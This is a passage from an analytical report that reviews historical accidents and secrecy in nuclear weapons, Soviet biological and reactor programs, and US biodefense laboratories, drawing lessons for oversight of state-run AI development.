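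A Sandia history in the National Security Archive's collection gives another reason for the delay. In the mid-1970s, reviewers found that they could not predict how any of the weapons would behave in some accidents, but senior officials decided that more study and gradual replacement would be enough because no weapon had yet detonated by accident. Sandia then named four types that needed urgent attention, including the B53 bomb, which was closely related to the Titan II's warhead. The Pentagon agreed in principle in 1979, but the same four types were still a concern years later.

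The dispute reached a crisis over the SRAM-A, a short-range missile carried by bombers on alert near runways. Its warhead lacked the new electrical system, and engineers had worried since 1974 that a fire on the aircraft could scatter plutonium or even cause a nuclear explosion. Stevens describes unanswered letters from Sandia in 1988 and 1989. Then Senator John Glenn, in New Mexico to campaign for a colleague, heard a briefing at Sandia and offered to raise the matter with the energy secretary. In the spring of 1990, the directors of the weapons laboratories testified to Congress and the *Washington Post* reported the problem. Defense Secretary Dick Cheney took the missiles off the alert bombers that June.

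The SRAM-A case supports the argument against security control on one point, because officials acted only after the problem reached Congress and the press. But several of the obstacles had little to do with military urgency. A private company might also worry about its reputation or prefer new products to repairs.

### The Drell panel

The House Armed Services Committee appointed three physicists, chaired by Sidney Drell, to review the safety of the weapons. All three had long advised the government, and one had directed a weapons laboratory. They praised the military for its professionalism and for having had no accident that spread plutonium since 1968. But they found that most weapons in the stockpile did not meet modern standards, and that serious problems had received no attention for at least ten years.

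New three-dimensional computer models also showed that the older two-dimensional ones had led experts to underestimate the risk of an unintended nuclear explosion for some warheads.

The panel paid particular attention to the W88 warhead on the Navy's new Trident II missile. The W88 used ordinary explosive, and the warheads sat around a rocket motor whose propellant could detonate. If someone dropped a missile while loading it onto a submarine, the motor might set off the warheads. The Navy had chosen this design in 1983 mainly to preserve the missile's range. A safer propellant in that motor would have reduced the range by less than 4 percent. Using insensitive explosive would have required giving up about 10 percent of the range, carrying seven warheads instead of eight, or accepting a somewhat smaller yield from each. Cheney said the W88 met all current standards, the Los Angeles Times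 (1990) reported.

The safety committees were part of the problem. The armed service that would use a weapon chaired the committees that reviewed its safety, and most members were officers or civilians who reported to that service. The panel saw a conflict between the members' safety role and their careers. The Energy Department's top weapons job had lacked a permanent occupant for more than three years. The House Armed Services Committee's report recommended that teams of outsiders challenge each design and be able to take disputes directly to the two secretaries if they could not be settled at a lower level. It also recommended requiring designers to prove that a weapon was safe, rather than accepting a lack of evidence of danger.

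The Los Alamos Study Group's *Nuclear Weapons Safety* reports that by the mid-1990s the government had dealt with most of the panel's concerns, largely by retiring old weapons. The end of the Cold War had made that much easier. The study group campaigns for disarmament, so it had little reason to overstate the weapons program's progress on safety.

### Minot

On August 29, 2007, airmen at Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota loaded six nuclear-armed cruise missiles onto a B-52, thinking that the missiles had dummy warheads. The aircraft stood overnight without the guards that nuclear weapons require and then flew to Louisiana, where a crew noticed the warheads about 36 hours after the error. Workers at Minot had skipped or botched several inspections, any of which should have revealed the error. The warheads' built-in safety devices were still in place, and a crash would probably not have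 caused a nuclear explosion.

The Air Force removed several commanders, and in 2009 it created a new command for its bombers and missiles. Investigators blamed a long decline in attention to nuclear work, which had lost prestige after the Cold War. The Drell panel had visited Minot in 1990 and been very impressed by its security. This lapse happened when readiness mattered less than it had for decades, so it is evidence against a simple link between urgency and danger.

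### What zero detonations can show

Defenders of the weapons program can reply that no accident with an American nuclear weapon has ever caused even a partial nuclear detonation, and that the strong links, the weak links and the insensitive explosive all came from the government's own laboratories. The second point is strong. The laboratories worked for a different department from the military, and some of their engineers pressed for the new devices for more than 15 years. The laboratories were independent enough to object but lacked the authority to take a weapon off alert.

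The first point needs some arithmetic. Let p be the chance that an accident causes a nuclear explosion. If p is the same every time and accidents are independent, the chance of no explosion in n accidents is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5 percent:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

For 32 accidents, it is about 9 percent. This doesn't mean that the risk was 9 percent, only that a risk that high would still have produced a clean record one time in 20. The bound depends heavily on what one counts:

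| What counts as a trial | Number | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| All accidents on the official list | 32 | 8.9% |
| Accidents that may have involved a complete weapon | 16 | 17% |
| Weapons known to be in those accidents | 29 | 9.8% |
| Weapons in any incident, 1950–1968 | 1,200 | 0.25% |

The second row is fairer than the first because a bomb without its capsule could not have caused a nuclear explosion, however badly the crew handled it. The third row treats bombs in the same crash as independent, although they went through the same impact or fire. The last row is less reassuring than it looks because it covers minor incidents as well as crashes, and some of the weapons probably had no capsule.

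Even 0.25 percent is 2,500 times the limit the Pentagon set in 1968. If the real chance per accident had been one in a thousand, there would still have been a 97 percent chance that none of the 32 accidents caused a nuclear explosion. It would take about three million accidents without a nuclear explosion to show from the record alone that the risk was below one in a million.

The evidence for a lower risk therefore has to come from tests and analysis of the weapons. That evidence is fairly good for modern designs, though the Drell panel thought nobody could confirm such small probabilities for every possible accident. It is much weaker for the early sealed weapons, given what happened at Goldsboro. When officials in the mid-1970s decided they could wait because nothing had exploded, they were relying on a record of at most 15 accidents with complete weapons. That record could not rule out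 a risk as high as 18 percent per accident.

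## Accidents kept secret, from Sverdlovsk to Chernobyl

The Pentagon's list of nuclear weapon accidents has gaps, but publishing it at least let outsiders look for recurring faults. When a government hides an accident or gives a false cause for it, people who run similar equipment may never hear what went wrong, and the fault can stay in place until it causes another accident. Doctors treating the victims may not know what they are treating. Most of the well-known examples are Soviet, so it is hard to tell how much of the damage came from secrecy and how much from dictatorship. A British reactor fire in 1957 helps separate the two.

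### The anthrax release at Sverdlovsk

Anthrax is a bacterial disease, mainly of livestock, whose spores can kill people who inhale them. *The 1971 Smallpox Epidemic in Aralsk, Kazakhstan* (Tucker and Zilinskas, 2002) reports that in the 1970s a Soviet military laboratory known as Compound 19 was producing huge quantities of these spores for weapons in Sverdlovsk, a city of 1.2 million people. In 1975, the Soviet Union ratified a treaty banning biological weapons.

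In April and May 1979, anthrax killed dozens of people in the south of Sverdlovsk. Soviet journals blamed contaminated meat. In 1988 Soviet physicians presented this account in the United States, reporting 79 intestinal cases, 17 skin cases and 64 deaths. Several American scientists who heard them, including the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, thought the account plausible but wanted more evidence.

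Meselson's team went to the city in 1992 and 1993. The KGB had confiscated the hospital records, so the researchers used a government list of the dead, drawn up to compensate families, along with interviews, gravestones and notes that pathologists had kept from 42 autopsies. *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues, 1994) identified 77 patients, 66 of whom died.

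The team then worked out where the victims had been and compared this with the weather:

- **Place.** The researchers knew both the home and the workplace of 66 of the 77 patients. In the first week of April, 60 of them had probably been at work, at home or at army classes in a narrow strip about 4 kilometers long, running south from Compound 19 to the edge of the city.
- **Date.** Five of those 60 lived and worked elsewhere and had come into the strip only for army reserve classes. The classes began on Monday, April 2, and the first recorded patient fell ill on April 4.
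- **Wind.** Records from a nearby airport showed that the wind blew along the strip for most of April 2. For the rest of the month, it blew from that direction in fewer than 2 percent of the readings.
- **Animals.** Livestock died of anthrax in six villages along the same line, up to 50 kilometers away.

Meselson and colleagues concluded that spores had escaped from Compound 19 into the air that day. Tainted meat would not explain why the cases fell along the path of the wind. A cloud widens as it travels, exposing more people to smaller doses, which counters the objection that an airborne release should have caused many more cases close to the laboratory. The team calculated that between 0.3 and 3 kilometers downwind, the dose at the center of the cloud fell by a factor of 40, while the total dose across its width fell by a factor of only 4. They estimated that the laboratory had released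 between a few milligrams and nearly a gram of spores.

The number of deaths remains uncertain. Tucker and Zilinskas say at least 85 people died. *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* cites witnesses who put the toll at about 105 and an article with an estimate as high as a thousand. Survivors were harder to trace than the dead, so the true death rate was probably lower than the 66 in 77 that Meselson counted.

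### The missing filter and the official admission

The usual explanation is that workers removed a clogged filter from an exhaust system and did not replace it. PBS Frontline got this story from Ken Alibek, a defector who had been second in command of Biopreparat, the nominally civilian part of the weapons program. Compound 19 belonged to the military, so Alibek was probably repeating what others had told him. Meselson and colleagues reached no conclusion about the cause of the release.

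Alibek also said that if the wind had blown toward the rest of the city, hundreds of thousands might have died. That estimate seems far too high. At a ceramics factory in the path of the cloud, 1 to 2 percent of the workers fell ill. Even if everyone in Sverdlovsk had been exposed as heavily, there would have been 12,000 to 24,000 cases at that rate. The missing filter is a believable cause, but there is little public evidence for it.

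Boris Yeltsin, the Communist Party chief of the Sverdlovsk region in 1979, became president of Russia in 1991. In April 1992 he acknowledged that the Soviet Union had broken the treaty for about 20 years. In May a newspaper quoted him as saying of the epidemic that "the KGB admitted that our military developments were the cause". He gave no details, and the head of his disarmament committee soon expressed doubt.

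### What secrecy did to the victims

Local doctors did not confirm anthrax until April 11, nine days after the release. By then at least 14 people had died, judging by the dates that Meselson's team collected. From April 12 the city sent suspected cases to one hospital with an intensive care unit, but much of the public response was still based on the story that meat was the source. Medical teams disinfected kitchens, posters warned against uninspected meat, and inspectors burned meat at checkpoints.

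The teams gave preventive antibiotics only to patients' households. Spores can stay in the lungs for weeks before they cause illness, and at least 27 of the 66 people who died did not fall ill until April 12 or later. Giving antibiotics to everyone who had been downwind might therefore have saved some of them. About 7,000 people lived in the most exposed area outside the military compounds, so treating them all would have been feasible.

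The authorities vaccinated about 80 percent of the 59,000 adults they considered eligible. They also had fire brigades wash buildings and trees, which would make little sense if the only danger was contaminated meat. Somebody in charge may have suspected the real cause without telling the doctors.

The weapons program kept growing. A new plant opened at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan in 1982, and by the late 1980s about 60,000 people worked in the program, according to Tucker and Zilinskas. In 1988 workers mixed anthrax spores made in Sverdlovsk with bleach and buried them on an island in the Aral Sea, where some of the spores survived. However, nobody has shown that the same accident happened again, and Meselson's team knew of no later human cases of anthrax in the region. Sverdlovsk is therefore strong evidence that secrecy harms victims and misleads outsiders, but weaker evidence that secrecy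 stopped the laboratories from learning.

### Smallpox at Aralsk

That island, Vozrozhdeniye, had been the main Soviet site for testing biological weapons outdoors. In 1971 ten people caught smallpox in Aralsk, a port of about 50,000 people on the northern shore of the sea, and three of them died. The Soviet Union had reported no smallpox since 1961. It kept the outbreak secret and did not notify the World Health Organization, even though international rules required it to. The facts became widely known only in 2002, when Tucker and Zilinskas published a translation of the official Soviet report.

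The first patient was a 24-year-old fisheries scientist who had just returned from a research voyage. The Soviet investigators thought she had probably caught smallpox ashore in one of the ports, though they also considered whether the disease had come from Afghanistan, where it was still common. Alan Zelicoff, a physician at Sandia National Laboratories, argues instead that a weapons test infected her as the ship passed the island. She told him in 2002 that she had never gone ashore.

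Other experts disagreed about his analysis in comments that Tucker and Zilinskas also published. Peter Jahrling, a US Army scientist, and Serguei Popov, who had worked in the Soviet program, found the case for a weapons test compelling. Ronald Atlas and Richard Clover considered the source unresolved. The ship came within about 15 kilometers of the island, but the records conflict on dates. The scientist who fell ill said nobody else on board did. Jahrling suggested she was more exposed because she worked on deck, including at night.

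Pyotr Burgasov, a former Soviet deputy health minister, told a newspaper in 2001 that a test had caused the outbreak. His word alone is not proof, because he had also helped write the account that blamed tainted meat for the Sverdlovsk deaths, but this time he was contradicting the official story.

Zelicoff also suggested that the virus was unusually deadly and resistant to vaccine. D. A. Henderson, who had led the worldwide campaign against smallpox, firmly rejected this. Several patients had received only one vaccination, decades earlier, and protection fades with time. New vaccinations also helped stop the outbreak.

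If a test did infect the scientist, secrecy probably delayed the diagnosis. One doctor gave her antibiotics and aspirin, and another thought her younger brother had hives. Neither had been told that the military was testing smallpox nearby. Once doctors recognized the disease, though, the government contained the outbreak while hiding it from the rest of the world. It closed off the city and vaccinated nearly all its people in less than two weeks.

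### Leningrad's warning and Chernobyl

The reactor explosion at Chernobyl in April 1986 is a much clearer case of a fault that remained after an earlier accident. The best account is *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), usually known as INSAG-7, a report by advisers to the International Atomic Energy Agency.

Chernobyl's reactors were RBMKs, a Soviet design that used graphite to sustain the chain reaction and water to carry away the heat. One dangerous feature of the design was that, in some conditions, extra boiling raised the power, because steam absorbs fewer neutrons than water does. The higher power then caused still more boiling.

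The other problem was that the control rods had graphite sections below the part that absorbs neutrons. When operators pulled a rod all the way out, its graphite hung in the middle of the core with 1.25 meters of water beneath it. Dropping the rod replaced this water with graphite. In its first moments, an emergency shutdown could therefore increase power at the bottom of the core.

In 1975 an accident at a Leningrad reactor of the same type as Chernobyl's showed that a local power surge could damage the fuel. Some experts consider it a forerunner of the Chernobyl accident, but it led to very limited changes. INSAG-7 found that Chernobyl's operators did not know the nature or causes of the Leningrad accident.

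According to Nuclear Engineering International, operators did receive a new rule after the Leningrad accident. They needed the chief engineer's permission to keep the reactor running if the equivalent of fewer than 26 control rods remained in the core, and had to shut it down if the number fell below 15. Staff at Chernobyl thought the rule was meant to keep the power evenly spread. They did not know that with too few rods inserted, steam could raise the power much more strongly. The computer that calculated the number was about 50 meters from the control desk and took 10 to 15 minutes to do so.

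On the night of the explosion the number was below the limit, and the operators probably did not know what it was. They were running a test at much lower power than planned, with almost all the rods withdrawn. As the flow of cooling water fell, more of the water turned to steam and the power probably began to rise. Then the rods went in, which probably made the surge much worse.

Classification does not explain all of this. The ministry that built Soviet nuclear weapons ran the Leningrad plant, while Chernobyl belonged to the electricity ministry, so habits of secrecy may well have kept the two plants from sharing information. But INSAG-7 blames poor communication between operating organizations, which can happen without secrecy. In 1983 staff at the Ignalina plant in Lithuania found the problem with the control rods. The chief designer told the other plants about it and promised changes,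 but he made none, apparently because people thought the dangerous conditions would never arise.

Soviet managers also had access to the lessons of the 1979 Three Mile Island accident in Pennsylvania, which investigators had discussed openly, but INSAG-7's foreword says the managers did not act on them. The Soviet nuclear regulator was too weak to resist pressure for production. Sharing more information would have helped only if someone had the authority to insist on repairs.

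Concealment misled the international experts who first examined Chernobyl. At a meeting in Vienna in August 1986, Soviet scientists blamed the operators almost entirely and did not mention the flaw in the control rods. Advisers to the International Atomic Energy Agency found this plausible and based their first report on it. Western analysts then found that this explanation did not fully account for the power surge, and some suggested that the rods had contributed. Soviet experts acknowledged the effect in 1987. INSAG-7, the advisers' revised report, still criticized the operators, especially for changing the test on the spot, but it withdrew several accusations, including that they had broken a rule by running the reactor at low power, since no such rule existed.

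The tainted-meat story had misled outsiders in much the same way. In both cases the experts were competent but depended on the Soviet government for evidence.

### The Windscale fire

Britain, a democracy with a free press, also hid part of the truth about a military reactor accident. It had built two reactors at Windscale, on the northwest coast of England, to make plutonium for bombs. By 1957 it also needed tritium for a hydrogen bomb, which it wanted to test before an expected international ban. Engineers adapted the reactors to make tritium as well, which reduced their safety margins.

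Neutrons knock carbon atoms in graphite out of place, which stores energy that can later escape as heat. Operators at Windscale therefore warmed the graphite periodically to release the energy gradually. On October 8, 1957, they thought the release was stopping too soon and heated the reactor again. Their instruments did not measure the hottest places. Two days later they found fuel on fire, which they finally put out with water. Filters on the chimney, which some engineers had considered a waste of money, caught much of the radioactive dust. But radioactive iodine reached nearby farms, and the government banned the sale of milk across roughly 500 square kilometers.

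William Penney, who ran Britain's nuclear weapons laboratory, led an inquiry that reported before the end of the month. Prime Minister Harold Macmillan refused to publish the full report because he feared it would discourage the US Congress from resuming nuclear cooperation with Britain. In November 1957 the government published a shorter account, which blamed poor instruments, staff mistakes and weak organization. The public could not read the full report until 1988. Until 1983, assessments of the health effects also left out polonium, which the reactor made for bomb triggers.

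So a democracy under military pressure also suppressed an inquiry, for reasons of foreign policy. But the public knew about the fire within days, and British scientists presented their survey of the contamination at a United Nations conference the next year. The reactors' operators also knew the main causes. They closed both reactors permanently, and in 1959 Parliament passed a law that led to a new nuclear inspectorate, although the law exempted the organization that ran Windscale. Because the reactors never restarted, we cannot tell whether their operators would have avoided another fire.

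Dictatorship made concealment more complete and longer-lasting. In Sverdlovsk the KGB could take the hospital records, and for years no newspaper or opposition party could challenge the official story. Dictatorship may also have made faults harder to fix even when people knew about them. Valery Legasov, who presented the Soviet account in Vienna, later called Chernobyl "the inevitable apotheosis of the economic system" of his country, according to IChemE, the British chemical engineers' institution.

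Secrecy is itself damaging when it keeps information from people who need it to prevent or treat harm. Macmillan's decision misled the public, but it hindered engineers' learning much less than the failure to tell Chernobyl's operators about the Leningrad accident did. So a confidential system for reporting AI accidents could still improve safety, provided every developer of similar models learned what had gone wrong and somebody could make them fix it.

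## Biosafety and insider risk in US government biodefense laboratories

Chernobyl's operators did not know about earlier accidents, and their regulator was too weak to demand repairs. American laboratories that study dangerous pathogens have a regulator that can shut them down, but the federal government runs many of these laboratories, including some that belong to the regulator's own parent agencies. If the government is lenient with its own laboratories, a government inspector might also be lenient with a government AI project.

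### The rules

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, has reported on these laboratories since 2007. GAO's *High-Containment Laboratories* (2017) describes the main rules. Laboratories work at one of four biosafety levels. Levels 1 and 2 are for pathogens that pose little to moderate danger. Level 3 is for those that can spread through the air or may cause lethal infections. Level 4 is for pathogens such as Ebola that are often deadly and may have no treatment. Staff at this level wear sealed suits with their own air supply or handle the pathogens inside sealed cabinets.

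A separate set of rules covers "select agents", which are especially dangerous pathogens and toxins. The list had 66 entries in 2017. Congress ordered the first version of the rules in 1996, after someone unlawfully obtained plague bacteria by mail order. Those rules covered only transfers between laboratories. After the anthrax attacks of 2001, Congress extended them to possession and use.

A laboratory that wants to keep select agents must register with the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) or with an office of the Agriculture Department. Inspectors visit before the laboratory starts work and again before each renewal of the registration, at least every three years. The FBI checks the staff. At the end of 2016 there were 276 registered laboratories, 238 of them registered with the CDC.

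### The anthrax letters

In September and October 2001, somebody mailed at least five envelopes of anthrax spores to two US senators and several news organizations. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. The notes inside were written to look like they came from Islamist terrorists, but the FBI eventually concluded that the spores came from the Army's infectious disease institute at Fort Detrick, Maryland. It blamed Bruce Ivins, who had worked on anthrax vaccines there for more than 20 years. Ivins killed himself in July 2008 while prosecutors were preparing to seek an indictment, so no court tested the evidence.

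The US Department of Justice's *Amerithrax Investigative Summary* (2010) makes the case against him:

- **Source.** Genetic tests linked the letters to a flask of spores, RMR-1029, that Ivins had created in 1997 and looked after.
- **Opportunity.** He was alone in the laboratory late at night in the days before both mailings, which was unusual for him, and he could not give a good reason.
- **Motive.** His vaccine program was in trouble, and the attacks revived it.
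- **Behavior.** He gave the FBI questionable samples from the flask, and he had a habit of mailing packages from distant post offices under false names.

The genetic tests relied on a few odd-looking colonies that appeared when scientists grew spores from the letters. These colonies carried mutations, and the FBI looked for four of the mutations in anthrax samples from laboratories around the world.

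The FBI later asked the National Research Council, part of the National Academies, to review the science. The council's *Review of the Scientific Approaches Used During the FBI's Investigation* (2011) found that the results were consistent with the flask being the source but did not prove it. Some of the same mutations could have arisen independently in another culture, a possibility the FBI had not examined rigorously. The council also found that preparing the powder could have taken from two or three days to several months, and that nobody could say how much skill it required. This weakens the Justice Department's claim that very few people could have made the powder. The council took no position on whether Ivins was guilty.

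The rest of the case is largely circumstantial. As many as 419 people could have had access to the flask or spores from it, according to ProPublica's *Secret reports with security spotty many had access to anthrax*. The FBI says it ruled out everyone else by checking alibis, skills and records. But it had earlier spent years investigating Steven Hatfill, another former institute scientist. It cleared him after concluding that he had never had access to the rooms that held the flask.

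If the Justice Department is right, the program that was supposed to protect Americans from anthrax supplied both the spores and the attacker.

### How Ivins kept his access

Strict vetting is one reason a state AI project might be more secure, but Ivins passed the vetting for his biodefense work. In 2011 a court-ordered panel, made up mostly of psychiatrists, concluded that his history of mental illness would have disqualified him from a "secret" clearance, and so from working with anthrax, if screeners had known about it when he started in 1980.

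CBS News' *Panel* reports that investigators could have found out about Ivins's psychiatric history. He left it off his annual medical forms, but he named a psychiatrist he had seen and signed waivers that gave investigators access to his records. They never interviewed her or read the records. In his last months at the institute, when he once had a black eye from a drunken fall, many colleagues saw him deteriorate but did not report it.

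The military granted Ivins a security clearance in September 2004, three years after the attacks, and did not require periodic reinvestigations until 2009. The Army took away his access to the attack strain in November 2007, after the FBI searched his house. He lost access to all the laboratories in March 2008, after he failed to report an accident promptly. The Christian Science Monitor's *How did anthrax suspect Ivins keep security clearance?* (2008) suggests that the delay may have been partly because the FBI did not want to alert him by starting a formal review.

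The panel knew the outcome of the case, which makes warning signs easier to see. Its chairman had also consulted for the FBI on the case. Most people with a psychiatric history are not dangerous, and stricter screening could lead some employees to avoid treatment or hide it.

The institute had trouble tracking its pathogens as well as its people. A few months after the attacks, Ivins tested his building for anthrax without permission, found some around his own work area, cleaned it up and told nobody in charge. The Justice Department treats this as a sign of guilt. The episode also shows that one employee could hide contamination at an Army laboratory from the safety staff. In 2009 the institute's commander halted most research so that staff could count the stocks, and they found more than 9,000 vials not listed in the database.

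A complete count would not have ruled out theft, because a thief could take a few spores, grow more elsewhere, and leave the right number of vials in the freezer. AI models are similarly vulnerable, since someone can copy a model's files without removing the originals.

### Live anthrax from Dugway

Dugway Proving Ground, an Army site in Utah, grew anthrax, irradiated it to kill the spores, and sent them to other laboratories for research and testing detection equipment. In May 2015 the Defense Department learned that some of the spores were still alive. A commercial laboratory in Maryland had found living bacteria in a shipment, according to KSL's *Army cites deep flaws at Dugway Proving Ground*.

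Officials first counted 86 laboratories that had received live spores. GAO's *Biological Select Agents and Toxins* (2018) puts the final count at 575 shipments to 194 laboratories and contractors between 2004 and 2015. Nobody became infected, though the US Army's investigation found that the recipients were in all 50 states and nine foreign countries.

Dugway relied on two assumptions that it had not adequately tested. One was that its dose of gamma rays killed every spore. Radiation kills a proportion of the spores, so the number of survivors depends on how many there were at the start. If a dose leaves one spore in ten billion alive, a batch of one billion will probably be sterile, but a batch of 100 billion will contain about ten live spores. There had been little research on how well irradiation worked. Dugway also supplied more anthrax to other laboratories than any other military facility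 did.

The other assumption was that a sterility test would reveal any survivors. Such a test puts part of the batch in conditions where live spores should grow. If the laboratory tests a fraction f of the batch and k live spores remain, the chance that the sample contains none of them is

(1 − f)ᵏ.

If the test uses 5 percent of a batch with ten surviving spores, the chance of missing them all is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 percent. With 100 survivors, the test would nearly always detect at least one. It would miss more contaminated batches if damaged spores needed extra time to recover and grow. These numbers are invented, but when investigators retested 33 of Dugway's supposedly dead batches, 17 grew live anthrax, according to a Defense Department account carried by US Forces Korea.

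The two official investigations explained the failure differently. In July 2015, a Pentagon review found that staff appeared to have followed their protocols, but that the protocols for radiation doses, sterility tests and preventing contamination were deficient, Inside Defense reported. The review held no one accountable, according to Stars and Stripes' *DOD live anthrax sent to labs was a massive institutional failure* (2015).

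The Army's own investigation, released in January 2016, described a "culture of complacency" in which staff did not always follow the rules. Commanders had played down earlier mishaps in reports to headquarters or blamed them on outsiders, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Army report*. The investigators recommended considering discipline for 12 people, including Brigadier General William King, who had once commanded Dugway. But they did not conclusively link the management failures to the shipments, Federal News Network reported.

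The faulty protocols probably explain the live spores better than complacency does, since careful staff following them would also have shipped live spores. Complacency helps explain why the problem lasted 12 years. Army Times' *Egregious safety failures at Army lab led to anthrax mistakes* (2016) says top officials had several warning signs and took no action. These accounts give little sign that anyone was in a hurry, so Dugway is weak evidence that wartime urgency makes laboratories unsafe.

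The civilian regulator did not catch the problem either. Its inspectors were due to visit Dugway several times in those 12 years. But the select-agent rules did not cover dead anthrax, so shipments that wrongly tested as dead were treated as exempt.

The Defense Department began tracking biosafety incidents at a senior level only after the discovery. By March 2018 it had carried out 18 of the Army's 35 recommendations, but it had no way to measure whether they worked. It had also missed a February 2017 deadline to tell Congress whether another laboratory or a company should take over some of the work. GAO found that the Army still had not fully separated the people who test equipment from those who develop it.

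### The lapses of 2014

A year before the discovery at Dugway, the CDC made a similar mistake with anthrax. In June 2014 a laboratory at its Atlanta headquarters tried to kill some of the bacteria with an inadequate chemical treatment, then sent samples to other CDC laboratories with weaker protection. Days later, staff noticed bacteria growing on a plate they had thought was sterile. Dozens of employees may have been exposed, but nobody fell ill.

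While investigating, senior officials also learned that a CDC flu laboratory had accidentally contaminated a mild bird flu virus with the deadly H5N1 virus and shipped it to an Agriculture Department laboratory. Researchers there discovered the mistake when their chickens died. They told the CDC flu laboratory in May, but CDC leaders did not learn of it for about six weeks.

The CDC's director temporarily closed both laboratories, and the head of the anthrax laboratory resigned. On July 11 the CDC announced that it had stopped shipping high-hazard biological materials while it reviewed its practices, according to Safety+Health's *High-containment labs need oversight, GAO says*.

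In the same month, workers clearing out a Food and Drug Administration (FDA) storage room on the National Institutes of Health (NIH) campus near Washington found vials of smallpox from the 1950s, two of which still contained live virus. Countries had agreed to keep smallpox at only two sites, the CDC and a laboratory in Russia. According to National Geographic (2016), the vials had sat in a refrigerator since the 1970s because nobody had kept a proper inventory. NIH then searched its other buildings and found more forgotten material, including ricin and plague bacteria. No penalty appears to have followed.

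All three lapses happened in civilian agencies, so poor control of pathogens was not a specifically military problem.

### Two shutdowns at Fort Detrick

The CDC was tougher on the Army in July 2019, when it ordered the Army institute to stop work with select agents. A flood in 2018 had disabled the plant that sterilized wastewater from the institute's laboratories. The institute switched to a chemical system, and CDC inspectors found leaks and staff who did not follow containment procedures.

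Some research resumed in November, and full operations resumed the following March. There was no known release outside the laboratories. The CDC cited national security when it declined to explain its order in detail, so outsiders learned about the wastewater problem mainly from the institute. Still, a civilian agency kept the Army's main biodefense laboratory partly or wholly closed for about eight months. This is strong evidence that military control can coexist with an outside reviewer with the power to stop work. But the United States was not facing a biological emergency in 2019, so this case does not show whether the CDC would do the same in a crisis.

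NIH runs a separate civilian laboratory at Fort Detrick, which studies Ebola and other level 4 pathogens. In March 2025 a contractor there damaged a colleague's protective equipment during a personal dispute, according to The Blaze's *Vindictive researcher at high-security NIH lab risked deadly outbreak over petty dispute*. NIH's director said he did not hear about it for weeks. The new acting head of the institute that runs the laboratory uncovered the violations on his first day, according to The DisInformation Chronicle, a journalist's newsletter.

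NIH halted research on April 29. It fired the contractor, according to an official quoted in Legal Insurrection's *HHS Officially Suspends Research at NIH High-Security Pathogen Lab*, and padlocked the freezers. A source cited in Schemmel's *HHS halts work at high-risk infectious disease lab following repeated safety violations* (2025) said safety incidents had been occurring since the Biden administration. Most of these claims come from officials of the next administration, who had a political reason to blame their predecessors. The health department said it acted as soon as it found out, but the halt came seven weeks after the incident.

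Nearly a year later, outsiders still did not know exactly what had happened. In March 2026 Senator Chris Van Hollen (2026) and two other Maryland lawmakers asked for the findings of an FBI investigation, the date the shutdown had ended, and any changes to safety rules. By then, NIH had moved the laboratory to a different division. Although the government had been willing to stop its own work, it had not shown the public that the laboratory was safer afterward.

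### A regulator with laboratories of its own

GAO says an effective regulator should be structurally separate from the organizations it oversees. By that standard, the CDC division that enforces the select-agent rules is more independent of the Army's laboratories than of the CDC's own, because the Army belongs to a different department. Most CDC laboratories are outside that division, but they ultimately answer to the same agency head.

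There is some evidence of leniency. The select-agent program referred various laboratories for investigation after they failed to kill a pathogen completely, but it did not refer two such incidents in 2014 at the Department of Health and Human Services, the CDC's parent, according to GAO findings reported by HSToday. The program had no consistent written criteria for referrals, so the difference could reflect disorganization rather than favoritism, though the lack of criteria also made any favoritism harder to detect.

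Other departments had a similar problem. Their officials often did not report inspection results to senior leaders because no rule required it, which made it hard to notice that separate lapses had a common cause. GAO had warned in 2009 that oversight was fragmented and relied on self-policing, and in 2017 it was still finding problems with the regulator's independence.

In Britain, an independent health and safety agency regulates laboratory biosafety. It took on this role after foot-and-mouth disease escaped in 2007 from a site at Pirbright shared by a government-funded laboratory and a private vaccine maker. The farm ministry had been regulating laboratories there while also paying for some of their work, and a review recommended transferring regulation to the safety agency. An independent inspector could still miss a leaking drain or a bad sterility test, but would have less reason to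 ignore one.

NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposes to replace its guidelines on genetic engineering with a policy on all biological hazards, reduce paperwork for low-risk research, and strengthen the safety committees inside research institutions. These committees are useful because their members know the work, but they are not an outside check.

### Universities, companies and the missing count

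Universities and companies have also had serious lapses. In 2006 a researcher at Texas A&M University caught brucellosis, a bacterial disease, after cleaning a chamber that contained the bacteria. Blood tests later suggested that other workers had been exposed to the germ that causes Q fever. The university did not report either incident to the CDC, although the rules required it to. A watchdog group uncovered them in 2007 by requesting university records. The CDC suspended the university's select-agent research, and the university later paid a $1 million fine.

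A private laboratory made a mistake much like Dugway's. From 2011 it repeatedly sent toxic ricin to a Homeland Security training center, and the department did not discover this until November 2016.

In several of these cases, an outsider with a reason to look found the problem. A customer tested Dugway's spores, Agriculture Department researchers saw their chickens die, and campaigners requested Texas A&M's records. But public-records requests reveal little about a classified laboratory, which may also have no outside customers to test what it makes.

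Accident rates would be a better comparison, but nobody has a complete count of accidents. For *High-Containment Laboratories* (2016), GAO looked for cases between 2003 and 2015 in which laboratories failed to kill a pathogen completely. The regulator knew of 10, and GAO found another 11. The true total is unknown, partly because the reporting form had no question about this kind of failure.

Uneven reporting can make the safer operator look worse. Suppose Army laboratories have ten accidents per million hours of work and report 80 percent of them, while university laboratories have 15 and report 40 percent. The Army would report eight accidents per million hours and the universities six, even though the universities' true accident rate is 50 percent higher.

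Incident totals also depend on the counting rules. Dugway's failure could count as one incident, 17 bad batches or 575 shipments, and it would not have been counted at all before May 2015.

Harsh penalties could also reduce the number of reported mishaps. According to The Spokesman-Review's *American scientists see prosecutions as part of federal campaign against them* (2026), the administration has stepped up arrests of federal scientists who study viruses. Some of those arrests may be justified, but fear of prosecution may discourage scientists from reporting mishaps, and officials could mistake the drop in reports for an improvement in safety.

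## Dissent and normalization of deviance in hierarchical and classified organizations

Scientists who fear prosecution may hide their mistakes, but an organization can also fail to act on warnings when nobody has been threatened. The best-documented examples are the losses of two NASA space shuttles. Challenger broke up 73 seconds after launch on January 28, 1986, and Columbia broke up during reentry on February 1, 2003. All seven people aboard each shuttle died. Before each breakup, engineers had warned of the danger and managers had judged it acceptable.

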